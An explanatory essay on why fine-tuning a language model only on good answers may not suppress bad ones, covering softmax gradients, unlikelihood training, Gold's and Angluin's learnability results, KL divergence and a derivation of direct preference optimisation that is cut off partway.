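# Why imitation alone does not teach a language model what to avoid: negative examples and direct preference optimisation

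## Fine-tuning on good answers and the claim that it leaves bad ones alone

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this mostly means supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on prompts paired with good answers, so that those answers become more probable. Many researchers hold that SFT alone cannot teach a model what to avoid, because the training data contain only good answers. Preference methods train on a bad answer alongside a good one. A popular example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from May 2023.

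Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant on a language model. The shop refunds purchases only within 30 days of delivery, but the assistant's replies occasionally mention a nonexistent website form that extends the period to 90 days. The shop collects a thousand correct replies to customers' questions and fine-tunes the model on them. The claim is that the assistant may well still mention the form after this training.

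A tribunal has heard a similar case. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Mr Moffatt, that he could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's web page ruled out retroactive applications, as the law firm Lerners recounts. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him $650.88. The chatbot may not have been a language model, but the mistake is the same.

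### How a model gives an answer a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $a_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The exponential is always positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. The probabilities also add to one, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall.

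To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and computes the next distribution. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. If each token in a hundred-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003 and a log-probability of about −10.5. Every possible answer has a log-probability, including the one about the 90-day form.

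In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of an enormous quantity of existing text. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes that text as "only positive examples of fluent language", with no labels to mark statements as false. In the technical paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that any real corpus contains errors and half-truths. They also prove that even if the corpus had no errors, a well-trained model should still be expected to make some, especially on arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. A shop's refund period is close to being such a fact, and thirty, sixty and ninety days all make fluent sentences.

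After pretraining, a model can produce good continuations, bad ones and many that are neither. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gave the right name and then moved on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

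### What the fine-tuning loss contains

SFT is the first step from the rambling model to the concise one. A loss is the quantity that training makes smaller, and for $N$ prompts $x_i$ with good answers $y_i^+$ the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i)$$

Lambert points out that fine-tuning uses the pretraining loss on different data. The main changes are smaller batches, a lower learning rate and a mask over the prompt. With the mask, the model learns to predict replies and not customers' questions.

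For the shop, $N$ is a thousand, and the loss contains only the log-probability of one correct reply to each of the thousand questions. It does not include the 90-day form or any grade for how good a reply is. *RIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to train on mixed data, describes ordinary SFT as giving every training sample the same positive weight. If the shop's thousand replies had included an invented policy, SFT would have made that more probable too.

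SFT does push against the bad answer, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a customer asks for a refund after six weeks, and the model gives its first token these probabilities: "No" 0.5, "Yes" 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.2. The correct reply in the training set begins with "No". Differentiating through the softmax shows that one training step raises the score of "No" in proportion to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's own probability. The score of "Yes", which leads to the invented form, therefore falls in proportion to 0.3.

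The push doesn't distinguish good alternatives from bad ones, though. It lowers "Sorry" by 0.2, even though "Sorry, refunds end after 30 days" is a good reply. The push is also weak when the bad token is already rare. An opening with probability 0.001 gets a push of only 0.001, but it would still appear about a hundred times in a shop's hundred thousand conversations of this sort.

Fine-tuning on a good answer directly lowers the probability of a bad one only at the first token where they differ. Each term in the loss depends on the text before it, which in the training set is always the beginning of a correct reply, so no term covers what the model writes after a bad opening such as "Yes, you can". If the model does start that way, what follows can improve only through parameters that all the predictions share. These indirect effects can be large, and they can help or hurt, so the algebra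 of a single token is not enough to determine how fine-tuning affects bad answers.

### Bringing the bad answer into training

The usual way to include the 90-day form is in a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. A person, another model or an automatic test decides which answer is preferred. In the shop's case, the preferred answer states the 30-day rule and the rejected answer offers the form.

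Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs indirectly. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the recipe for chatbots in 2022, and Lambert sets it out in three steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model to follow instructions. This is SFT.
2. People compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Its loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer.
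3. The language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

In the third step, the developer normally keeps a frozen copy of the model, usually the one produced by SFT, and penalises the model being trained for moving too far from this reference model. DPO also uses a reference model, but it computes its loss directly from the pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

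The source of the answers also matters. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as a human writer or a different model. Lambert distinguishes a strict use of "on-policy", in which the current version of the model must have produced the answer, from a looser one that accepts answers from the checkpoint at which preference training began. If the shop samples its rejected replies from its own assistant, it gets mistakes the assistant makes, whereas if it pays someone to write bad replies, it may spend effort on mistakes the assistant would rarely make.

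The negative gradient is the part of an update that lowers the probability of a specified answer. Its simplest form is the SFT gradient with its sign reversed, which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) applies to low-scoring answers. Unlike the incidental downward push in SFT, this push does not fade as the bad token becomes rare. For a token with probability 0.001, the downward push on its score is 0.999. This helps if the aim is to get rid of the token, but it also raises concerns about stability, which *RIFT* treats as the core difficulty in learning from bad samples.

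### Where the claim comes from

The complaint that likelihood training ignores bad outputs predates chatbots. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) were concerned with dull, repetitive text, not false or harmful answers. Language models of the time tended to get stuck repeating themselves, and many researchers tried to fix this by changing how they picked tokens from the model's distribution. Welleck and colleagues argued that "the likelihood objective itself is at fault".

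Their remedy adds a term to the loss for tokens that ought to be less probable, which they call negative candidates. For a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates at step $t$, the loss becomes

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. The effect is easy to see in the refund example. With "Yes" as the negative candidate and $\alpha = 1$, the formula that Welleck and colleagues derive gives these pushes on the scores:

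| First token | Probability | Push from likelihood alone | Push with the unlikelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.71 |
| Yes | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Sorry | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.11 |

The push against "Yes" doubles, and the push against the harmless "Sorry" falls by almost half. This is what a targeted push looks like.

To test the method, Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 50 words of a passage and had it write 100 more, always choosing the most probable next word. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were repeats, which was 0.6% in human text and 44.2% in continuations from the model trained with the ordinary loss. Adding the unlikelihood term reduced the share to 28.3%, and a further 1,500 updates that penalised repeats in the model's own continuations reduced it to 5.8%.

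Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts real text (lower is better), hardly changed: it was 25.64 for the ordinary model and 26.72 for the final one. The two models were nearly equal by this measure of imitation, yet the ordinary model repeated itself more than seven times as often. This is probably the paper's most instructive result for the present question. The drop in repetition is less surprising, since the new term penalised repetition directly, but human judges also preferred the new model's text to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons, which used a different decoding method. However, a program can detect repeated phrases, while recognising an invented refund policy requires someone who knows the real one.

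The idea was not new in 2019. Welleck and colleagues trace it to older methods that raise the scores of true examples and lower those of negative ones, such as the structured perceptron of 2002. They also credit He and Glass, who had recently used "negative training" to discourage generic and malicious replies in dialogue.

The chatbot version of the argument dates from spring 2023. John Schulman, described as the lead developer of ChatGPT in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, gave a talk at Berkeley on 19 April about why language models make things up. In an essay written the same month, Goldberg (2023) repeated and extended Schulman's argument that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it has not learned teaches it to make things up. Goldberg added that supervised learning allows only positive feedback, while training a model on answers it produces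 itself also allows negative feedback when an answer is wrong.

Goldberg was more tentative about this than some later writers. He thought negative feedback was part of the reason for reinforcement learning, but he said the weakness of demonstrations might or might not show up in practice, and he gave more weight to Schulman's argument. He used "reinforcement learning" for any method with an external scoring function, so he was contrasting kinds of feedback rather than algorithms. His contrast therefore applies fairly naturally to DPO, which appeared a month later.

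Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase in 2023, and that an influential hypothesis was that a rather small set of good examples could be enough, because pretraining had already supplied nearly all the knowledge. He rejects both and writes that a model learns from RLHF which kinds of response to avoid. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, similarly writes that models learn form from SFT and taste from preference tuning. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes much further and argues that specifying what to avoid can be sufficient.

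### What "cannot" might mean

People may mean different things when they say that imitation cannot teach a model what to avoid, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one claim with evidence for another.

They may mean that good examples do not contain the information about what to avoid. The shop's thousand replies are consistent with an assistant that applies the 30-day rule to everything. If none of the replies concerns shoes, they are equally consistent with an assistant that offers 90 days on shoes and applies the 30-day rule to everything else. More training on the same replies cannot distinguish the two unless something else favours the simpler rule. Learning theory studies what a learner can determine from positive examples and under which assumptions. Adding bad examples would not solve the problem completely either, since OpenAI notes that some errors are inevitable even with labels.

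They may mean instead that the loss has no term that specifically lowers the probability of bad answers. This follows from the formula and needs no experiment. But the formula alone doesn't show how the probability of bad answers will change during training. The correct reply and the invented one share most of their words, so training on the first might even make the second more probable. To find out, researchers have to record the log-probabilities of both kinds of answer during training.

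The claim may instead mean that the bad behaviour persists in practice, which is what the shop cares about. Testing this requires a controlled experiment that trains two copies of one model on the same good replies, gives only one copy the rejected replies as well, and then counts the policies each invents when answering new questions. A developer's report that its model improved after preference training is weaker evidence, because the second stage usually adds new prompts and more training as well as the bad answers.

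Either of these meanings can hold without the other. The 90-day form might vanish after SFT although no reply ruled it out, because pretraining had already associated a careful tone with accurate replies. It might also persist after training on pairs, if the rejected answers contained different mistakes. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* also relies on pretraining to explain how penalties alone could work, since suppressing wrong answers shifts probability to whatever the model already favoured. But if pretraining can supply the good answers that a developer leaves out, it may also supply some knowledge of the bad ones. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which compares SFT, unlikelihood training and DPO as baselines, points out that a penalty on a wrong answer, unlike SFT, does not specify what the model should produce. For example, an assistant trained only against the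 90-day form may offer 60 days instead.

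## Theory: what good examples alone can determine

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about learning a language from correct sentences only. He treated a language as a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. A teacher picks one language from a collection the learner knows and presents its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string the learner guesses the language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the language in the limit if its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct.

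### A learner that no example corrects

Suppose a trainee at the online shop has to work out the refund policy from a log that lists only approved refunds. Each entry gives the number of days since delivery. The limit might be any whole number of days, or there might be no limit. If the true limit is 30 days and the trainee guesses that there is none, every entry will fit the guess, including any added later, because a shop with no limit would approve every refund that this shop approves.

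A cautious trainee could always guess that the limit is the longest delay in the log so far. This works for every policy that has a limit, since an approval on the last permitted day eventually appears in the log. But if the shop has no limit, the trainee keeps raising the guess and never concludes that there is none.

Gold proved that every strategy fails on at least one policy in a collection like this one. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains in plain terms how the proof constructs a failure for any given learner. The teacher shows approvals on day one until the learner guesses a one-day limit, then adds approvals on day two until it guesses a two-day limit, and so on. If the learner always follows, it never stops changing its guess, so it fails on the policy with no limit, which is the policy that the full log comes from. If it stops following at some stage,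 the teacher repeats the same days forever, and the learner fails on the policy whose limit is the last of those days.

The difficulty disappears if the trainee also sees refused requests, because they can guess "no limit" until the first refusal and then guess the longest delay approved so far.

Johnson was writing about children. A child who took "Kicked Mary the boy" to be good English would never hear a correct sentence that ruled it out, yet children don't end up speaking a larger language that allows it. Researchers disagree about whether parents supply the missing corrections, and *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites work on both sides.

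Johnson also corrects a common misreading by pointing out that the theorem is about collections of languages. Any single language is trivially learnable. For example, a trainee who always guesses 30 days gets this shop right without opening the log. A learner's biases and strategies affect which language in the collection it fails on, but it still fails on at least one. The theorem therefore shows that no method gets every possible policy right from approvals alone, though a pretrained model could still get the 30-day rule right.

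In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Each language needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no smaller language in the collection also contains. The no-limit policy has no tell-tale, since any finite list of approvals also fits some long enough limit. If the only possibilities were 30 days, 60 days, 90 days and no limit, an approval on day 91 would be a tell-tale for no limit, and the trainee could safely guess the strictest policy that fits the log. What good examples can determine therefore depends on which policies the learner has already ruled out. Pretraining presumably rules out many for a language model, though nobody can list those that remain.

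In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) later studied learners that ask several kinds of questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one item belongs to the unknown set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole hypothesis, and the teacher returns a counterexample if it is wrong. For example, a trainee who proposed "no limit" might hear that the shop refuses requests on day 45.

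Negative answers can provide very little information, however. If the unknown set contains a single string of 20 binary digits, a learner that tries one string at a time may need 1,048,575 questions, because each "no" eliminates only one possibility. If it may propose any set as a hypothesis, 20 questions are enough, because it can choose proposals for which every counterexample eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities. A person who marks a chatbot's reply as unacceptable is answering a membership query. Angluin doubted that even an expert could reliably answer equivalence queries, and suggested testing the hypothesis on random labelled examples instead.

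### Generating without identifying

A support assistant has to write acceptable replies, and it may not need to work out exactly what the policy is to do so. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) changes Gold's game to reflect this. The learner still sees strings from an unknown infinite language, but now it has to output new strings from that language. It succeeds if, after some point, every string it outputs is new and valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection whose members can be put in a list. The algorithm gets no feedback and sees no invalid strings.

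Their simplest example has two languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. A learner that has seen only even-length strings cannot tell which language is the true one, but it can still output a new even-length string, which is valid in both. The general algorithm builds a chain of candidate languages that fit the examples, each lying inside the one before. The true language eventually joins the chain, and every candidate further along lies inside it. The algorithm's output is therefore valid if it generates from far enough along the chain, even though it never learns where the true language is.

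This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim about imitation, because the algorithm learns to avoid every invalid string after seeing only valid ones. However, its output loses variety, because the candidates may become ever smaller parts of the true language. An assistant could similarly avoid inventing policies by answering every question with some variation on the 30-day rule.

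Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a generator often cannot have both consistency and breadth. A generator is consistent if it ends up producing only new, valid strings, and it has breadth if it can produce every valid string it has not seen. No generator that writes token by token can achieve both for a collection of languages that is not identifiable in Gold's sense. If one did, the set of strings it could produce would match the true language, so an algorithm could identify the language by comparing the candidates with that set. The result holds even when the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by a hostile teacher.

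*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) examines the same trade-off. Kalavasis and colleagues credit it with finding a collection of languages for which no generator of any kind has breadth. They also point to later work by Kleinberg and Wei, whose algorithm stops making errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language. If a generator receives strings labelled as invalid as well as valid ones, full breadth without errors is possible for every countable collection.

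Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether an algorithm can detect errors in someone else's model. The detector sees true statements, can check whether the model produces any given statement, and must eventually decide whether the model produces anything false. From true statements alone, detection is possible exactly when the collection of candidate languages is identifiable. If a detector exists, it can be used to identify the true language by treating each candidate as a model's output. The detector rejects candidates that contain false statements, and the examples rule out those that are missing true ones, which leaves the true language.

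| Task | Valid examples only | Valid and labelled invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the language | Only collections that meet Angluin's condition | Every countable collection |
| Generate new valid strings | Every countable collection | Every countable collection |
| Generate all valid strings and no others | Only collections that meet a variant of Angluin's condition | Every countable collection |
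| Detect whether a model produces errors | Only collections that meet Angluin's condition | Every countable collection |

Negative information can also save examples where it isn't strictly necessary. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, calculated how many distinct examples are enough for a generator to succeed on any language in a finite collection. For a simple class that they call partially ordered languages, the bound is

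$$|\Sigma|^{(|\mathcal{C}|-f)(s-1)+1}$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols, $|\mathcal{C}|$ the number of languages, $s$ the size of the largest automaton that describes one of them, and $f$ the number of membership questions the learner may ask. With two symbols, five languages and automata of size four, it is 65,536 examples without questions and 1,024 with two questions. For context-free languages, a richer class, no algorithm can compute such a bound, with or without feedback. For some collections too large to list, unlimited questions make generation possible where positive examples alone do not, as *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a later paper that shares its main title with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, proves.

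### What these results leave out

The theorems concern ideal learners. They mostly ignore how much computation a learner needs, and many guarantee success only after a finite but unknown time. They also assume that every statement is either valid or invalid and that all labels are correct.

The positive result of Karbasi and colleagues assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a label, so the detector only needs to check whether the model also produces one of them. In practice, a shop could not list every false sentence about its refunds. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. They present the theorem as support for RLHF, but the support is rather loose, because the theorem is about detection and RLHF uses comparisons between a limited number of answers.

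Most of these results also concern which strings a generator can produce at all. A softmax gives every string some probability, so by this standard every language model produces errors and has perfect breadth. The shop cares whether the 90-day form appears once in ten conversations or once in a million, but the two cases are the same under definitions based only on possibility.

Frequencies can also be evidence. If customers often ask for refunds after six weeks, a thousand approvals with none later than day 30 would be very surprising at a shop with no limit. A learner that accepts a small risk of error can infer a limit from this, but it needs some information about how often late requests arrive. Random sampling alone isn't enough. Kalavasis and colleagues cite Angluin's proof that it does not make an unidentifiable collection identifiable.

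### The withheld example and the unknown answer

Goldberg drew on this kind of theory for one of his two main arguments against relying on demonstrations. A hostile or negligent teacher can mislead a learner by withholding the examples that would expose a wrong hypothesis, unless the learner states its hypotheses, asks about them and gets truthful answers.

Gold's teacher must eventually show every sentence in the language. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) studies what happens when part of the language never appears. This premise is realistic because any finite training set leaves something out, just as the shop's thousand replies may leave out shoes.

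It is less clear that the remedy has to be a bad answer. One more good reply, stating that the 30-day rule covers shoes, would settle the matter as well as a rejected reply offering 90 days. It would also exclude 45 and 60 days, provided the learner assumes that the question has one right answer. Overgeneralisation is a more serious problem where many replies are acceptable, as with tone or style. A fixed set of preference pairs can omit shoes as easily as a set of demonstrations can. Goldberg's argument actually supports letting the model answer and checking what it produces, and even this catches the mistake about shoes only if someone asks about shoes.

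His other argument, which he took from Schulman, concerns questions whose answers the model has not learned. Suppose the training set includes the question of who founded the shop, with the correct name as the answer. If the model learned the name in pretraining, fine-tuning strengthens a useful connection. If it did not, it may memorise this one answer, which does no harm. But developers want fine-tuning to generalise, and the model may instead pick up a habit of producing a plausible name when it has none stored.

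The same example can therefore help one model and harm another, which is why Goldberg warned against training open models on ChatGPT's answers. An open model might learn to make up facts by imitating answers based on facts that only ChatGPT had stored, and it might learn to decline questions that it could have answered.

Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds", which seems too strong, because whether it holds depends on how the model generalises. OpenAI's paper on hallucination cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. The increase fits the argument, but the initial reduction does not.

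A developer can also demonstrate "I don't know". Goldberg anticipated this and noted that it is difficult to choose the questions, because the developer doesn't know what the model knows, and teaching it to decline, say, all questions about people would be a poor substitute. But the developer can find out roughly what the model knows by asking it each question ten times and comparing the replies with the correct answer. The developer then writes "I don't know" as the target wherever the model is usually wrong. Training on these targets is ordinary SFT, and every answer in the data is a good one.

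I find this reply largely convincing against the claim about the loss, since the loss does not need a negative term here.

It is weaker against the claim about information, because someone has to look at the model's mistakes to choose the targets. The targets also go out of date as the model changes.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to abstain. Goldberg noted that developers cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it, and suggested starting with demonstrations. The scoring must also make abstaining better than a poor guess. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ on average, which is better than abstaining only if $p$ is above 0.75. If a wrong answer scores 0, any guess with some chance of being right is better on average than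 abstaining. OpenAI argues that most benchmarks use this kind of scoring and so reward guessing, and reinforcement learning on the same scores would reward it too.

### One step of fine-tuning on three answers

Whatever an ideal learner could conclude from good examples, SFT learns from them by gradient descent, and the gradient is simple enough to work out by hand. Treat whole answers as single options, each with a score $a_i$, which researchers call a logit. If A is the good answer, the loss is

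$$-\log p_A = -a_A + \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = A]$, where the last term is 1 for A and 0 for every other answer. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta a_i = \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[i = A] - p_i)$$

This is the same rule as for single tokens: the target, with all its weight on A, minus the current probabilities.

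Let A be the correct reply about 30 days, with probability 0.20, and B the reply that offers the 90-day form, with probability 0.30. C stands for all other replies and has the remaining 0.50. A step of size one adds 0.80 to A's score and subtracts 0.30 from B's and 0.50 from C's. After the softmax, the probabilities are about 0.459, 0.229 and 0.312.

B became less probable, but C's probability fell by a larger proportion, so B's share of the probability on answers other than A rose from 37.5% to about 42%.

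In a real network the scores are not independent, because the same parameters produce all of them. A simple way to model this is to give each answer a feature vector $\phi_i$ of length one and let its score be $w \cdot \phi_i$, where $w$ holds the parameters. A gradient step on $w$ then changes the scores by

$$\Delta a_i = \eta \sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)(\mathbf{1}[j = A] - p_j)$$

The replies about 30 and 90 days share most of their words, so suppose their overlap $\phi_A \cdot \phi_B$ is 0.8 and C overlaps with neither. B's score now changes by 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.30 = +0.34.

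| Answer | Before | After one step, no overlap | After one step, overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.459 | 0.326 |
| B (90-day form) | 0.30 | 0.229 | 0.392 |
| C (everything else) | 0.50 | 0.312 | 0.282 |

Training on the correct reply has made the invented one more probable. If training continues with steps of the same size, B's probability reaches about 0.40 after the second step and doesn't fall below its original 0.30 until the seventh. The overlap of 0.8 is arbitrary, but in this example any overlap above about 0.38 makes B more probable on the first step. Training on a preference pair would also push directly against B. Researchers have measured rises in the probability of rejected answers while fine-tuning real models.

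### Perfect imitation and where it falls short

B does eventually fall in this example, even with the overlap. If every demonstration gives answer A, enough training moves nearly all the probability there. More generally, let $p$ be the distribution of answers in the data and $q$ the model's distribution. Apart from a constant, the average SFT loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

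$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. If the people who write the demonstrations never offer the 90-day form, a model that imitates them perfectly never offers it either, and a negative example would have nothing to fix. The case for negative examples therefore rests on the ways in which real imitation is imperfect.

One of these is a shortage of data. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that a model that matched an error-free distribution would make no errors, but points out that this would take a prohibitive amount of data. The paper's lower bound on errors comes from using the model as a classifier. Take a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share that this classifier gets wrong,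 the model's own rate of errors satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If the classifier gets 10% wrong and $\delta$ is 0.02, at least 17.7% of the birthdays that the model generates are wrong. The bound is most worrying for facts that appear once in the data. A shop can repeat its refund period in hundreds of replies, so the bound gives it less cause for concern.

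Errors can also compound, because SFT does not train the model to continue text that already contains a mistake. If the model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each token and recovers at once, a hundred-token reply contains 0.1 wrong tokens on average. If everything after the first mistake is wrong too, the average is about 4.9, and for small error rates it grows roughly with the square of the reply's length. One remedy is to penalise the mistake. Another is to let the model make a mistake, have a person write a good continuation from that point, and train on the continuation, which still teaches the model by imitating good text.

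Finally, the model may be unable to represent the data. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that can only spread its probability evenly over a rectangle. Maximum likelihood fits the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, even if most of that rectangle is invalid.

The same thing happens with three answers in a row if the model can only spread its probability evenly over neighbouring answers. Suppose the data contain the first and third equally often and never the second, which is wrong. To cover the data, the model has to include all three, so it gives the wrong answer a third of the time. Its forward KL divergence is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. If it produced only the first answer, it would never be wrong, but the divergence would be infinite because the third would have no probability.

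Reverse KL divergence exchanges the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

By this measure, the model that covers all three answers scores infinity, because it produces an answer that has zero probability in the data. The model that produces only the first answer scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. In the terms used by Kalavasis and colleagues, finite forward KL corresponds to breadth and finite reverse KL to consistency.

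A developer can estimate the gradient of forward KL from demonstrations. Reverse KL is an average over the model's own answers, so optimising it requires some judgement of how good each answer is. Demonstrations don't provide that judgement for answers that no demonstrator wrote. Hanneke and colleagues supply this missing information through an oracle that identifies invalid outputs. Even then, a learner may need exponentially many queries if its final model has to come from the original restricted class, though a polynomial number is enough if it may use a more flexible model.

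Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, apply the distinction to language models. They show that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples and some forms of contrastive training are mode-seeking, and can move probability onto a subset of good answers faster than maximum likelihood. They expect the advantage to be greatest when the best answers are improbable under the reference model. They write that supervised methods can work well without a negative gradient or on-policy samples when those answers are already probable. The shop's assistant usually gives the correct reply and only occasionally invents the 90-day form, so it may well be one of these easier cases.

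## How direct preference optimisation uses a good and a bad answer

For a prompt $x$, direct preference optimisation compares the preferred answer $y^+$ with the rejected answer $y^-$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method's loss from the objective that RLHF already used. If half of people believe a misconception, a model that imitated people perfectly would state it in half of its answers. The researchers wanted a model that knows about the misconception without stating it that often.

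### From choices to rewards

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose. Suppose every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that measures how good it is. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95%. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, because the formula depends only on the difference.

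The reward model in RLHF is a classifier trained to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the recorded choices.

People may not choose this way. If they prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO, like RLHF before it, relies on the approximation that single scores can replace pairwise choices. This approximation probably matters little for the shop, where the reply about 30 days should always be preferred to the reply about the 90-day form.

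### The best model for a given reward

RLHF then looks for a model $\pi$ whose answers earn a high reward on average, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the language model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

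This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, so dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

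The sum $Z(x)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the quantity to be minimised into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, the best model is $\pi^*$.

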